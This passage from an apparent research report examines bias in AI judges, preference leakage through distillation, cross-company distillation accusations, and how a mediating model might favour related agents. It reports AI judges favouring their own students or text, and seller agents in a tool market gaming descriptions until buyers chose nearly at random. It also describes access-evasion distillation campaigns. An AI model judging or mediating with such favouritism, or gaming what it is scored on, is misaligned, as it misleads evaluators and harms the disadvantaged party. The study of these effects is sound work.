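Another approach is to have a second model check the judge. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four kinds of cue in the prompt that can bias a judge: a claim that most people chose a certain answer, an expert's endorsement, an irrelevant remark, and the user's own opinion. Qwen2.5-72B answered factual questions containing these cues, and a model from another family read its reasoning and gave the final answer.

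Accuracy was 80.5 percent without a checker, 82.4 percent with GPT-4o as the checker, and 88.4 percent when the researchers chose a checker for each bias. The whole gain over GPT-4o came from questions where the user stated an opinion. For those questions, the checker was Zhipu AI's GLM-5.

A poorly chosen checker lowered accuracy. On questions with the majority-opinion cue, Kimi-K2.5 answered 87.5 percent correctly on its own and Qwen answered 83 percent correctly, but accuracy fell to 40 percent when Kimi checked Qwen's reasoning. If the researchers had chosen checkers only for resisting bias on their own and behaving differently from Qwen, they would have picked Kimi for all four biases, and overall accuracy would have been 66 percent. Choosing a good checker required labeled examples of each bias.

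Preference leakage would be harder to check in this way. A checker can notice the cues in Wang and colleagues' experiment because they appear in the prompt, but nothing in the prompt shows that one of the answers came from a model trained on the judge's outputs.

### Panels of judges

Using a panel of several judges should dilute any one judge's favoritism, but the choice of judges matters. Awuni and colleagues compared other panels with a balanced one that had a judge from each of the four model families in their study. When one judge came from the same family as one of the candidates, 18.5 percent of pairwise outcomes differed from the balanced panel's.

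Some of that comes from changing the panel at all rather than from favoritism, since dropping one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2 and 13.4 percent of outcomes. The balanced panel can also be wrong, so a changed outcome may be an improvement. Still, a close result can depend on which models are on the panel. Awuni and colleagues recommend that no candidate's family dominate the panel and that evaluators report how the outcomes change with other panels.

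A panel can also give some judges more weight than others. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* tested a method that bases each judge's initial weight on its accuracy on questions with known answers. The method then reduces the weight of judges that tend to make the same mistakes as the rest of the panel, and reduces it further for judges that share mistakes with the model under evaluation. GPT-5's vote might therefore count for less when the panel judges a model that makes the same mistakes as GPT-5.

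The panel consisted of GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers set the weights on 500 questions and tested them on another 500. Simple majority voting was right 84.7 percent of the time and the weighted panel 88.2 percent. But weighting the judges by accuracy alone reached 88.1 percent, so nearly all the gain came from giving more weight to the more accurate judges. Accounting for shared mistakes helped a little more with wrongly approved answers, which fell from 10.9 to 10.4 percent of all approvals.

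The modest gain fits with other evidence that panels contain less independent judgment than their size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on deciding how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether it follows from it or contradicts it. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, their votes carry about as much information as

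$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

On the main dataset, the nine-judge panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. Kohli also tried established methods for weighting votes, which closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. In *SLMJury*, the best panel of three small judges was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

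Mixing different kinds of judges makes their votes more independent but not always more accurate. In a test by Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were equivalent to about 1.4 independent voters, while a panel of six leading models and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.8. By majority vote, the three models were right 93.3 percent of the time and the mixed panel 91.5 percent.

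### When the judges share a teacher

These studies measure whether judges make mistakes on the same questions. If all the judges favor the same model, adding more can make the result worse.

Taking a majority vote doesn't reduce a bias that all the judges share. Suppose two answers are equally good and each judge has a 60 percent chance of picking the one from a particular student model. If the judges vote independently, a majority of three picks that answer 65 percent of the time, and a majority of nine picks it 73 percent of the time. If they always vote alike, the majority still picks it 60 percent of the time. Averaging scores doesn't help either, because if every judge gives the student an extra half point, its average also rises by half a point.

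In the independent case, the judges' errors are uncorrelated, so the formula above counts nine judges as nine full votes. A panel can therefore look independent by this measure and still consistently favor one model.

A panel of judges could all favor a chatbot if they and the chatbot were trained on the same model's outputs. Suppose three companies each train a judge on GPT-4o's answers, and a fourth trains a chatbot on the same answers. The judges come from different companies and the chatbot wasn't trained on their outputs, but all four models may have learned the same habits from GPT-4o. If the judges reward those habits, the whole panel will score the chatbot too high. Nobody has tested this directly, though the inheritance experiments make it plausible.

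The human verdicts that Li and colleagues collected on 100 questions allow a rough check of how a panel of judges handles leakage. The table shows the win rate, in percent, of the student named first, comparing people's verdicts with the average from GPT-4o, LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini 1.5.

| Students compared | People | Average of three judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's against Gemini's | 53.0 | 49.3 |
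| LLaMA's against Gemini's | 36.0 | 34.0 |
| GPT-4o's against LLaMA's | 62.0 | 72.0 |

In the two comparisons with Gemini's student, the panel's average came within four points of the human verdict, much closer than Gemini did alone, because GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 partly offset Gemini's favoritism. In the last comparison, all three judges overrated GPT-4o's student, so averaging couldn't correct the error, and GPT-4o alone was closer to the human verdict than the panel was.

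Choosing judges from different companies doesn't ensure that their biases offset one another. Wang and colleagues measured how similarly models responded to five test prompts and found that the Qwen and GPT models were about as similar to each other as models from a single family.

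## Evidence of shared lineage among rival developers' models

Models from rival companies, such as Qwen and GPT, could answer alike because one learned from the other's outputs or because both learned from the same source. Some developers disclose whose outputs they used, but most leading companies don't, so outsiders have to rely on accusations by competitors and governments, and on tests of the finished models.

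### Lineage that developers disclose

In March 2023, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. Vicuna, trained on about 70,000 shared ChatGPT conversations, followed within weeks. The Stanford team published its examples and other groups published similar collections, so developers could train on GPT's answers without querying OpenAI's models.

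UltraFeedback is one of these collections, and it supplied the prompts for Li and colleagues' experiments. It also contains answers from many models and GPT-4's ratings of them. The company Hugging Face trained its Zephyr model on ChatGPT dialogues and on those ratings. Two otherwise unconnected developers can therefore train on the same model's outputs by downloading the same dataset.

Large companies sometimes disclose a teacher too. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's Phi-4 as explicitly designed to learn from GPT. DeepSeek built its small R1 models on Qwen or Llama. If R1 itself learned from OpenAI's models, as US agencies allege, each small model has ancestors at three companies. The inheritance experiments suggest that a judge can still favor a model connected to it only through an intermediate model.

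Some models are also built from another model's weights. Fortune (2026) reports that Alibaba counts more than 300,000 derivatives of its open Qwen models. A derivative starts with everything the original learned, including anything the original learned from another company's model. Whether a model is a derivative can be disputed. In July 2025, Huawei denied that one of its Pangu models had copied elements of Qwen, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025).

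### What Anthropic and the US agencies allege

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's outputs for training. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic based these attributions on IP addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

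On September 10, Anthropic extended the accusation to seven companies. The table shows the figures from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and daily averages calculated from them.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
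| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The totals aren't comparable because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's total is about a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate is more than half of Alibaba's. Anthropic also attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba in a June letter to US senators, according to a report carried by Euronext. That count covers April 22 to June 5 and overlaps with the later one, so the two can't be added together.

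Anthropic gave no totals for the other two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax. It said SenseTime had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A count of a company's own queries to Claude would not include text acquired this way.

Two days before Anthropic's September report, the NSA, CISA and FBI published their own accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. If so, several of these companies' models were trained on outputs from the same group of American models.

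Some details of the advisory are doubtful. The agencies say DeepSeek collected data for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources. Those models came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release in January. DeepSeek may have used them for later updates, but then the advisory's dates for the data collection would be wrong.

The agencies also allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's report doesn't confirm this. Anthropic wrote that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or Mythos models, and the only attempt to distill Fable that it describes is one Zhipu abandoned. Its account of Moonshot mentions only Opus, a different line of Claude models. The agencies may have had other evidence.

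### The replies, and what each side stands to gain

The companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed reported them. Alibaba did not immediately respond in June. It did not immediately respond in September either, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

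Moonshot employee Randy Xian gave the most specific reply in July, after a White House adviser accused the company of distilling Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. He pointed out that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also quotes outside experts who saw no evidence for the accusation and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

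The timing is a good argument that Fable did not supply most of K3's training data, but a weaker one against a late round of fine-tuning, which takes far less time than training a model from scratch. Fable was also available before July 1. The US government restricted it in mid-June, about a month before K3's launch, according to *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026). The copyright argument is irrelevant to lineage, because a student model picks up the same traits whether or not its training was lawful.

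China's commerce ministry also cited the short interval between releases. In a statement translated by CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, it said that the accusations lacked evidence and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models, but it named none of them. If US companies did so, lineage runs in both directions, and a Chinese judge model could favor an American model trained on its outputs, just as Claude might favor Qwen.

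After the September advisory, China's foreign ministry called the claims unfounded and credited the country's progress to self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique and threatened countermeasures. In the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) complained in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory gave no evidence. They have a point, because the advisory lists who used which models without showing how the agencies know.

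Everyone in this dispute has something to gain. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and in its February statement it used the accusations to argue for US export controls on chips. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that the company was also calling for government help against distillation ahead of a planned stock-market listing. The US agencies want to protect an American lead, and China wants to avoid sanctions on its companies. But Anthropic can see traffic to its own models that nobody else can, and OpenAI has complained too. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

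More recent evidence comes from Reuters journalists, who are not party to the dispute. In November 2026 they reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and found that Chinese organizations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic rivals (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Many of these documents come from the developers themselves, so they are better evidence of training than a competitor's account of its own traffic.

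### From exchanges to training data

The disclosures are mostly about exchanges with Claude, with some claims about training and almost nothing about which habits survived in the released models. Exchanges may never be used for training, and even if they are, they might not leave a lasting habit in the released model.

Anthropic's most detailed claim about training is that Alibaba had Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, turned the transcripts into fine-tuning data, and used them to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic didn't explain how it knew which versions received the data. In some cases it may have observed the training directly, because the companies also used Claude for programming. SenseTime, for instance, allegedly had Claude write its distillation software and launch and monitor training runs.

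The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much preference leakage to expect. The 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba are about 5,000 times the 30,000 examples from which Li and colleagues' student models picked up the habits of their teacher models. But one programming task can take many exchanges, developers discard some data, and a large commercial model is trained on far more text than those student models were.

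The tasks the companies gave Claude also matter. DeepSeek allegedly had it grade answers against a list of criteria, and Xiaomi had it judge answers too. Most of Zhipu's exchanges went into cleaning up reasoning the company had already collected. Training on a teacher model's choices between answers caused far less leakage than training on its text, so a million grades may cause less leakage than far fewer full answers.

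Anthropic said that the companies mainly wanted reasoning, programming and tool use, none of which depends much on prose style. But the US agencies' list for DeepSeek also includes creative and professional writing, and their list for Alibaba includes customer service dialogue. Writing and dialogue data are more likely to pass on the habits that judges seem to reward.

### Looking for traces in the finished model

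Lee and colleagues tried to measure distillation by examining only models' outputs, using models mostly from 2024. In one test, a program repeatedly rewrote questions such as "Which team or company developed you?" to trick a model into misidentifying itself, and GPT-4o-mini checked the replies. On the strict version, which counts only false claims to be another known model, DeepSeek-V3 failed 25 percent of the time. Thirty-two percent of Qwen-Max's failures involved Claude. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao produced almost no suspicious replies.

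People rechecked samples of these verdicts for four models. On the strict test, GPT-4o-mini was correct on 96 to 100 percent of the replies it flagged and 91 to 98 percent of those it passed. These figures measure how well it spotted a false identity, not how often a false identity means that one model learned from the other.

There are good reasons to doubt that models that fail the strict test more often have learned more from other models. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B failed 28.8 percent of the time, and the instruct version only 8.2 percent. Lee and colleagues conclude that base models are more distilled, but an instruct model is a base model with further training, so it can't have learned less from other models. More likely, it has learned its own name. Phi-4, which did learn from GPT, didn't get the highest score because it usually named Microsoft, alone or together with OpenAI.

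A base model can also pick up a false identity from chatbot text on the web without anyone intending to distill another model. Models developed outside China can misidentify themselves too. When Claude gave a wrong answer in Chinese about its own identity, a rumor spread that Anthropic had distilled Qwen, but *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?* found no proof that it had.

In the other test, a language-model judge rated from 1 to 5 how closely two models' answers resembled each other. The table compares four models' answers to mathematics questions with those of R1 and OpenAI's o1-preview, an earlier version of o1. DeepSeek trained two of the four on R1's answers, so we can check the method against known students. The other two are R1 itself and o1.

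| Model | Similarity to R1 | Similarity to o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| R1's Llama student (70B) | 3.78 | 3.76 |
| R1's Qwen student (32B) | 3.77 | 3.65 |
| R1 | not applicable | 4.68 |
| o1 | not tested | 4.50 |

The test barely distinguished the Llama student's real teacher from a model by another company. R1 resembled o1-preview far more than R1's own students resembled R1. It also resembled o1-preview more than OpenAI's finished o1 did. This might mean that R1 learned from o1-preview, or equally that the two models lay out mathematical solutions in a similar way. The students also matched R1 least closely in style, the feature that seems to matter most for leakage.

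As a check, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the test's own data, and its similarity score rose with each pass through the data. This shows that the test can detect answers a model has been trained on, but not that it can detect a general habit in a model's answers to new questions.

To judge what a positive result is worth, we would need to know how much more often it occurs in distilled models than in others:

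$$\frac{P(\text{positive result}\mid\text{distilled})}{P(\text{positive result}\mid\text{not distilled})}$$

The denominator is harder to estimate because it requires capable models that certainly never learned from the suspected teacher. Models from before ChatGPT would qualify, but they are too weak to make a good comparison. Training a modern model on carefully filtered text would provide a better control, but it would be expensive.

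Newer methods are better at identifying a model's teacher. The reference-model method was right about all seven distilled models, but with only seven models, its true success rate could be as low as 65 percent. It is also easier to identify the teacher of a model known to have had one than to decide whether a model had one at all.

Tests of hosted models can also mislead if the service sends requests to a different model. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own, and that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 in one ten-day period. If this is true, a researcher who tested Moonshot's Kimi through such a service might find clear traces of Claude in the answers even if Kimi itself had none. Researchers can avoid this problem by downloading the model's weights and running them directly.

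Researchers could also test for the bias directly. If data from Claude shaped Qwen 3.5 and its successors, Claude may favor them more, relative to other judges, than it favors earlier Qwen models. An increase would not prove that distillation caused it, since Claude could favor the newer models for other reasons. But the test would show whether Claude judges them fairly, which their training records alone could not.

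## A mediating model between rivals' agents

If Claude had to settle a dispute between two companies' agents, it might favor one whose model had learned from Claude's outputs. No published experiment seems to have tested this. Researchers have used language models to mediate between people and let them divide work or points among other models, but they haven't varied whose outputs those other models learned from. Any claim about how such training affects mediation is therefore an inference from studies of judging.

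### The nearest experiments

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, came closest. Agents running on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Each agent proposed a mediator, the agents voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to let the winning mediator play for it. Average payoffs were 7 percent of the way from the all-defect payoff to the all-cooperate payoff without mediators, and 70 percent of the way with them.

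The mediators in these games were fixed, public rules, such as "cooperate if everyone delegates, and otherwise defect". Such a rule doesn't depend on how the agents write, so a familiar style gives no advantage. But it works only where someone can list the possible actions in advance, which is rarely possible in a commercial dispute.

In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, GPT-4.1 read what each side wrote, but both sides were people. Pairs of participants negotiated the sale of a web domain. GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person privately and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted it. Both accepted 87 percent of the time. The revisions mostly added other terms and rarely changed the price. A mediator that looks for extra gains in this way has less room to favor one side than one that divides a fixed sum.

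Other experiments had models choose among agents. In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let each of eleven models hand parts of a task to any of the other ten. Some chose a model from their own company 1.5 to 3.7 times as often as chance would predict, though others showed no preference for their own company. The models saw one another's names, so their choices may reflect what they had learned about each name. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), models split ten points between two other agents, one of which shared the model's arbitrary group label. The label alone produced 6 to 9 points of favoritism.

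An experiment on lineage could use students like those Li and colleagues trained. Two copies of one base model, one trained on outputs from GPT-4o and the other on outputs from Gemini, would bargain as buyer and seller. The experimenters would set the item's value to each side, so they would know which price split the gains evenly. GPT-4o and Gemini would each mediate the same disputes, and the students would then swap roles. If each mediator's prices favored its own student in both roles, lineage would be the likely cause.

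### Who learned from whom

Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent with equally good cases ask a mediator to divide 100. Let $f_B$ and $f_S$ be the undeserved favor, in points, that each agent gets because of its lineage. If the two effects simply add up, the buyer's agent receives

$$50+f_B-f_S$$

and the seller's agent receives the rest.

If only the buyer's agent learned from the mediator, $f_S$ is zero and the outcome tilts toward the buyer. The judging experiments support this case best. Placing another model between the mediator and the agent might not reduce the tilt much, since an extra generation hardly reduced leakage in Li and colleagues' tests.

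Favoritism may not make up for an agent's weakness, though. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had nine models score applications with cover letters written by eleven models. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked DeepSeek-R1-8B's letters about two places below the middle, although the small R1 models learned from a larger DeepSeek model's answers.

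If both agents learned from the mediator to the same degree, the two favors cancel and each side gets 50. If they learned to different degrees, the difference between the favors remains. With $f_B=9$ and $f_S=4$, for example, the buyer's agent gets 55. This could happen if one developer fine-tuned its agent on the mediator's answers and the other only used the mediator to rank answers, a method that caused much less leakage in the training experiments. An observer who knew only that both agents learned from the mediator might wrongly assume the outcome was fair.

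The mediator may also have been trained on outputs from the model behind one of the agents. This could easily happen by accident. A company that wants a cheap mediator might train a small model on a leading model's decisions, as PayPal did for its judge, and later use it in a dispute where one side's agent runs on that leading model.

The best evidence for this case comes from the experiments with small trained judges, which seemed to learn to favor the model that taught them more readily from its verdicts than from its ordinary answers. A mediator trained on how one party's model decides disputes is therefore more concerning than one trained only on that model's answers to questions.

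*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) offers a hint from larger models that a judge favors models whose outputs it was trained on, but the evidence is too weak to show this. Seven models handled simulated customer complaints, and four of them also judged the conversations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored GPT-5 0.13 standard deviations higher than the other three judges did, and itself 0.15 higher. US agencies list GPT-5 among the models whose outputs DeepSeek collected. But the gap for GPT-5 shrinks by about half without the Llama judge, which rated GPT-5 unusually low, and DeepSeek didn't score GPT-4o any higher than the other judges did.

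Finally, the mediator and both agents may all have learned from another model. If they learned from it equally, the outcome favors neither side, but all three may share that model's mistakes. Suppose each of them misreads one contract clause in ten. If their errors are independent, all three misread the same clause in one case out of a thousand. If half of each model's errors come from the model they learned from, all three misread the same clause in about one case out of twenty. For example, they might all count a 30-day payment period from delivery when the contract counts it from the invoice, in which case neither agent would object and the mediator would approve the result.

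The same thing can happen when both agents descend from the mediator. A mistake shared by all three models may go unnoticed until someone else reads the contract, whereas unequal shares at least give the losing side a reason to complain. Goel and colleagues found that strong models improved more from training on a weaker model's labels when the two models' mistakes differed more. Similarly, a mediator that makes the same mistakes as the agents probably has less to add.

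### When a party would do better to leave

A biased mediator can keep both parties in the mediation only if the disfavored one still gains by taking part. Suppose each agent could get 45 without the mediator, perhaps through a hasty direct deal. If mediation gives them 100 to divide, an even split would leave each 5 better off.

Suppose two judges' win rates for the same agent differ by 18 points, about the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini in the opening example. If the two agents are equally strong and the judges are equally biased, one judge gives the agent 59 percent of the wins and the other gives it 41. If the judge that favors this agent is the mediator, and the win rates are treated as expected shares of the surplus, the related agent expects 59 and the unrelated agent expects 41. The unrelated agent leaves because it could get 4 more alone.

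Both sides then get 45, so even the favored agent does worse than the 50 a fair mediator would have given it. Its owner therefore has some reason to want a neutral mediator, provided the other side can detect the bias and has an alternative.

In general, if the tilt is $t$ points and each side can get $r$ alone, the disfavored agent stays as long as

$$50-t\ge r$$

With $r=45$, it tolerates a tilt of up to 5 points. With $r=30$, it would tolerate up to 20, so a 9-point tilt would cost it money but not drive it away. Bias is therefore likely to end mediation that adds little value. If mediation adds a lot, it will probably continue, and the bias will keep transferring money from one side to the other.

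The condition is an instance of a more general one in game theory. Robert Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and Correlation in Randomized Strategies*, introduced what we now call correlated equilibrium. In the usual telling, a mediator draws a combination of actions with known probabilities $\mu$ and privately recommends to each player its part. The players follow the mediator only if, for every player $i$, every recommended action $a$ and every alternative $a'$,

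$$\sum_{o}\mu(a,o)\,\bigl[u_i(a,o)-u_i(a',o)\bigr]\ge 0$$

where $o$ stands for the other players' actions and $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff. In words, a player who hears a recommendation and considers what it implies about the others must not expect to do better by ignoring it. In the example, the recommendation is to stay and the alternative is to leave. The difference for the unrelated agent is 41 − 45 = −4, so the condition fails.

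Tewolde and colleagues prove a related result for mediators that act on the players' behalf. If some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game, rational players can reach it with a suitable mediator. When both sides start from 45, an even split of 100 meets that requirement, but a split of 59 to 41 does not because it leaves one side worse off.

### How much the example depends on its assumptions

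The example's assumption of symmetric bias is convenient but doubtful. Measured against human verdicts, GPT-4o favored its own student by 5.4 points and Gemini favored its own by 12.8. If two agents were equally strong, the unrelated one would therefore get 44.6 under GPT-4o and 37.2 under Gemini. It would leave in both cases, but under GPT-4o the margin would be less than half a point, and GPT-4o's measured bias could be due to chance.

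Treating win rates as shares is a bigger assumption. A judge that prefers one agent's answer in 59 percent of comparisons may prefer it only slightly each time. If that judge is the mediator and divides money in proportion to how good it thinks each case is, it might split the surplus 51 to 49. If it must award everything to one side, as when an arbitrator has to choose between two extreme offers, the agent's expected share is 59 percent.

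Still, one model's behavior could realistically shift a deal by 9 points. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had models bargain as buyer and seller in a supply chain, and pairing models from different companies moved the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. How patient each side was had a larger effect, about 35 points.

The example also assumes that the unrelated agent knows about the tilt. An agent that doesn't know may stay and score 4 points lower than if it had left. But if developers keep training data secret, agents can also leave a fair mediator because they suspect a tilt. An agent that assigns probability $q$ to a 9-point tilt expects $50-9q$, and it leaves once $q$ exceeds five ninths, or about 56 percent.

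Letting each side reject the final proposal, as participants could in the web domain experiment, would limit the mediator's favoritism but not remove it. If each side can still fall back on 45 after seeing the proposal, neither has to accept less. But the mediator could still propose 54 to 46, and both agents would gain by accepting.

### The incentive to imitate the mediator

If a mediator favors agents trained on its outputs, developers have a reason to train their agents on those outputs. Suppose that doing so lowers a developer's payoff by 3 points, in the same units as the surplus, but gains it a 9-point tilt against an independent rival. If both developers do it, the tilts cancel and each ends up 3 points worse off than if neither had. The table gives the buyer's payoff first.

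| | Seller's developer stays independent | Seller's developer imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's developer stays independent | 50, 50 | 41, 56 |
| Buyer's developer imitates | 56, 41 | 47, 47 |

Each developer does better by imitating, whatever the other does. Against an independent rival it gets 56 instead of 50, and against an imitator it gets 47 instead of 41. Yet if neither imitated, each would get 50, which is better than the 47 each gets when both do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it remains one for any cost above 0 and below 9.

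The dilemma assumes that imitation brings favor without making the agent any better. In practice, developers train on a strong model's outputs mainly because it improves their own model. If that improvement is worth more than imitation costs, both developers may gain from imitating, and there is no dilemma. The game also assumes that both developers know in advance which single model will mediate, that the favors their agents receive are equal and cancel out, and that the developers have no enforceable agreement.

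The disfavored agent must also stay. If it can leave and get 45, as in the participation example, an imitator facing an independent rival gets 45 minus the cost of imitating:

| | Seller's developer stays independent | Seller's developer imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's developer stays independent | 50, 50 | 45, 42 |
| Buyer's developer imitates | 42, 45 | 47, 47 |

Now a developer benefits from imitating only if the other does too. The outcome is stable if both stay independent or both imitate, so which one occurs depends on what each developer expects the other to do. An agent's ability to leave can therefore remove the temptation to imitate, but only if the agent can recognize an imitator. When lineage is hidden, the agent may stay and accept 41, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. This gives developers a reason to disclose lineage, separate from leaderboard accuracy.

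Job applicants can already imitate an employer's model simply by using it to write their applications. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that, in simulations, applicants whose résumés came from the evaluating model were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. The advantage was much less reliable against résumés written by other models. DeepSeek-V3 favored its own résumés over those by GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3, but GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 showed no consistent preference for theirs. Because rival agents are also models, this second comparison better indicates how much imitation would help them.

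Imitation can also harm people who never chose it. Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, built a market in which ten seller agents wrote descriptions of real data tools and buyer agents chose among them. The sellers' only instruction was to get their tools selected more often. When the sellers ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, they copied the most popular descriptions until the buyers could no longer tell the tools apart. On the Amazon tools, the share of questions that the buyers' chosen tool could answer fell from 89 percent to about 30 percent, close to what random choice would give. With four other models as sellers, the buyers did about as well as before.

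These sellers imitated one another, not the buyers, and the study didn't involve lineage. But something similar could happen in mediation. If every agent learns to present every case in the form the mediator rewards, the form no longer helps either side, and the mediator may be less able to identify the stronger case, which would hurt the party that has it.

### Disputes with facts that the mediator can check

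Most of the evidence on preference leakage comes from open-ended questions, where a judge has little besides its own preferences to base its verdict on. A mediating model may also have documents to use, such as a contract, a delivery record or a bank statement.

Pagan and colleagues' hiring experiment shows how much this could matter. When the judges saw only the cover letters, they scored the most favored writer's letters 0.45 points above average on a ten-point scale. When they also saw the applicants' CVs, the largest advantage for any writer was 0.12 points. Scores for GPT-4o-mini's letters fell from 0.44 points above average to slightly below average.

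Including the CVs made the judges' shared preferences in writing matter less, but some judges still favored their own text. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters an extra 0.22 points and GPT-5-mini gave its own an extra 0.19, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its own no extra points.

Models can also do well on disputes that are mostly factual. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) examined disputes over the outcomes of questions on the prediction market Polymarket. Models with access to public information mostly reached the same rulings as the token holders whose votes settled the disputes. An observer can check such rulings against later evidence, but not a mediator's decision about whether an apology was adequate or a delay reasonable.

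Facts help only if the mediator gets them right. Goel and colleagues' questions all had known answers, yet their judges still gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled the judges' own. In a factual dispute, the mediator's bias should therefore depend less on a familiar style and more on errors it shares with an agent. Giving the mediator the documents themselves, not only the agents' summaries, would help with both.

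### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

Developers often train commercial agents with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens behavior that earns a reward. Nobody has measured preference leakage in agents trained this way.

Training an agent with rewards could weaken or strengthen the mediator's preference for it. An agent rewarded for closing profitable deals might gradually lose the style it copied from its teacher, especially if short, blunt messages work better. But if a judge built on the mediator's model supplies the reward, the agent could learn what the mediator favors without training on its text. A record that listed only whose outputs the agent had trained on would not show this connection.

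Agents can also adapt without further training. The sellers in Tang and colleagues' market saw only information about their own tools, the current descriptions, and how often buyers had chosen each tool, and that was enough for some to copy the winners. An agent that deals with the same mediator repeatedly could learn its preferences in a similar way, whether or not the two models are related.

### Hiding names

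A mediator that knows which model each agent runs on may respond to the name itself. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gave some agents the wrong model-family label and concluded that the visible label caused the effect on cooperation. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models tended to discount outsiders' views more than they boosted those of their own group. If this carries over to mediation, a mediator could disadvantage an agent from another model family even when none of the agents belongs to its own.

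Such effects don't always appear. In a simulated market, *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found no clear difference in how often agents sent improper messages to agents from their own provider and to others. But the result depended on which judge labeled the messages. When a GPT model did the labeling, sharing a provider was associated with more improper messages.

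Removing the names is easy and should prevent any response to labels, but the judge can still respond to the writing. In Awuni and colleagues' data, much of the extra support within a family was associated with how predictable the text was to the judge, which hiding names doesn't change.

A stricter approach would have each agent enter its price, delivery date and warranty in a fixed form, and show the mediator only those terms. Pagan and colleagues traced most of the judges' preferences to features such as readability and how closely a letter matched the job advertisement, and found little sign of any further "fingerprint". A form would remove most such features, but it would also remove explanations, and a mediator that can't read why a delivery was late may reach a decision that is worse for both sides.

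### Larger agents and longer conversations

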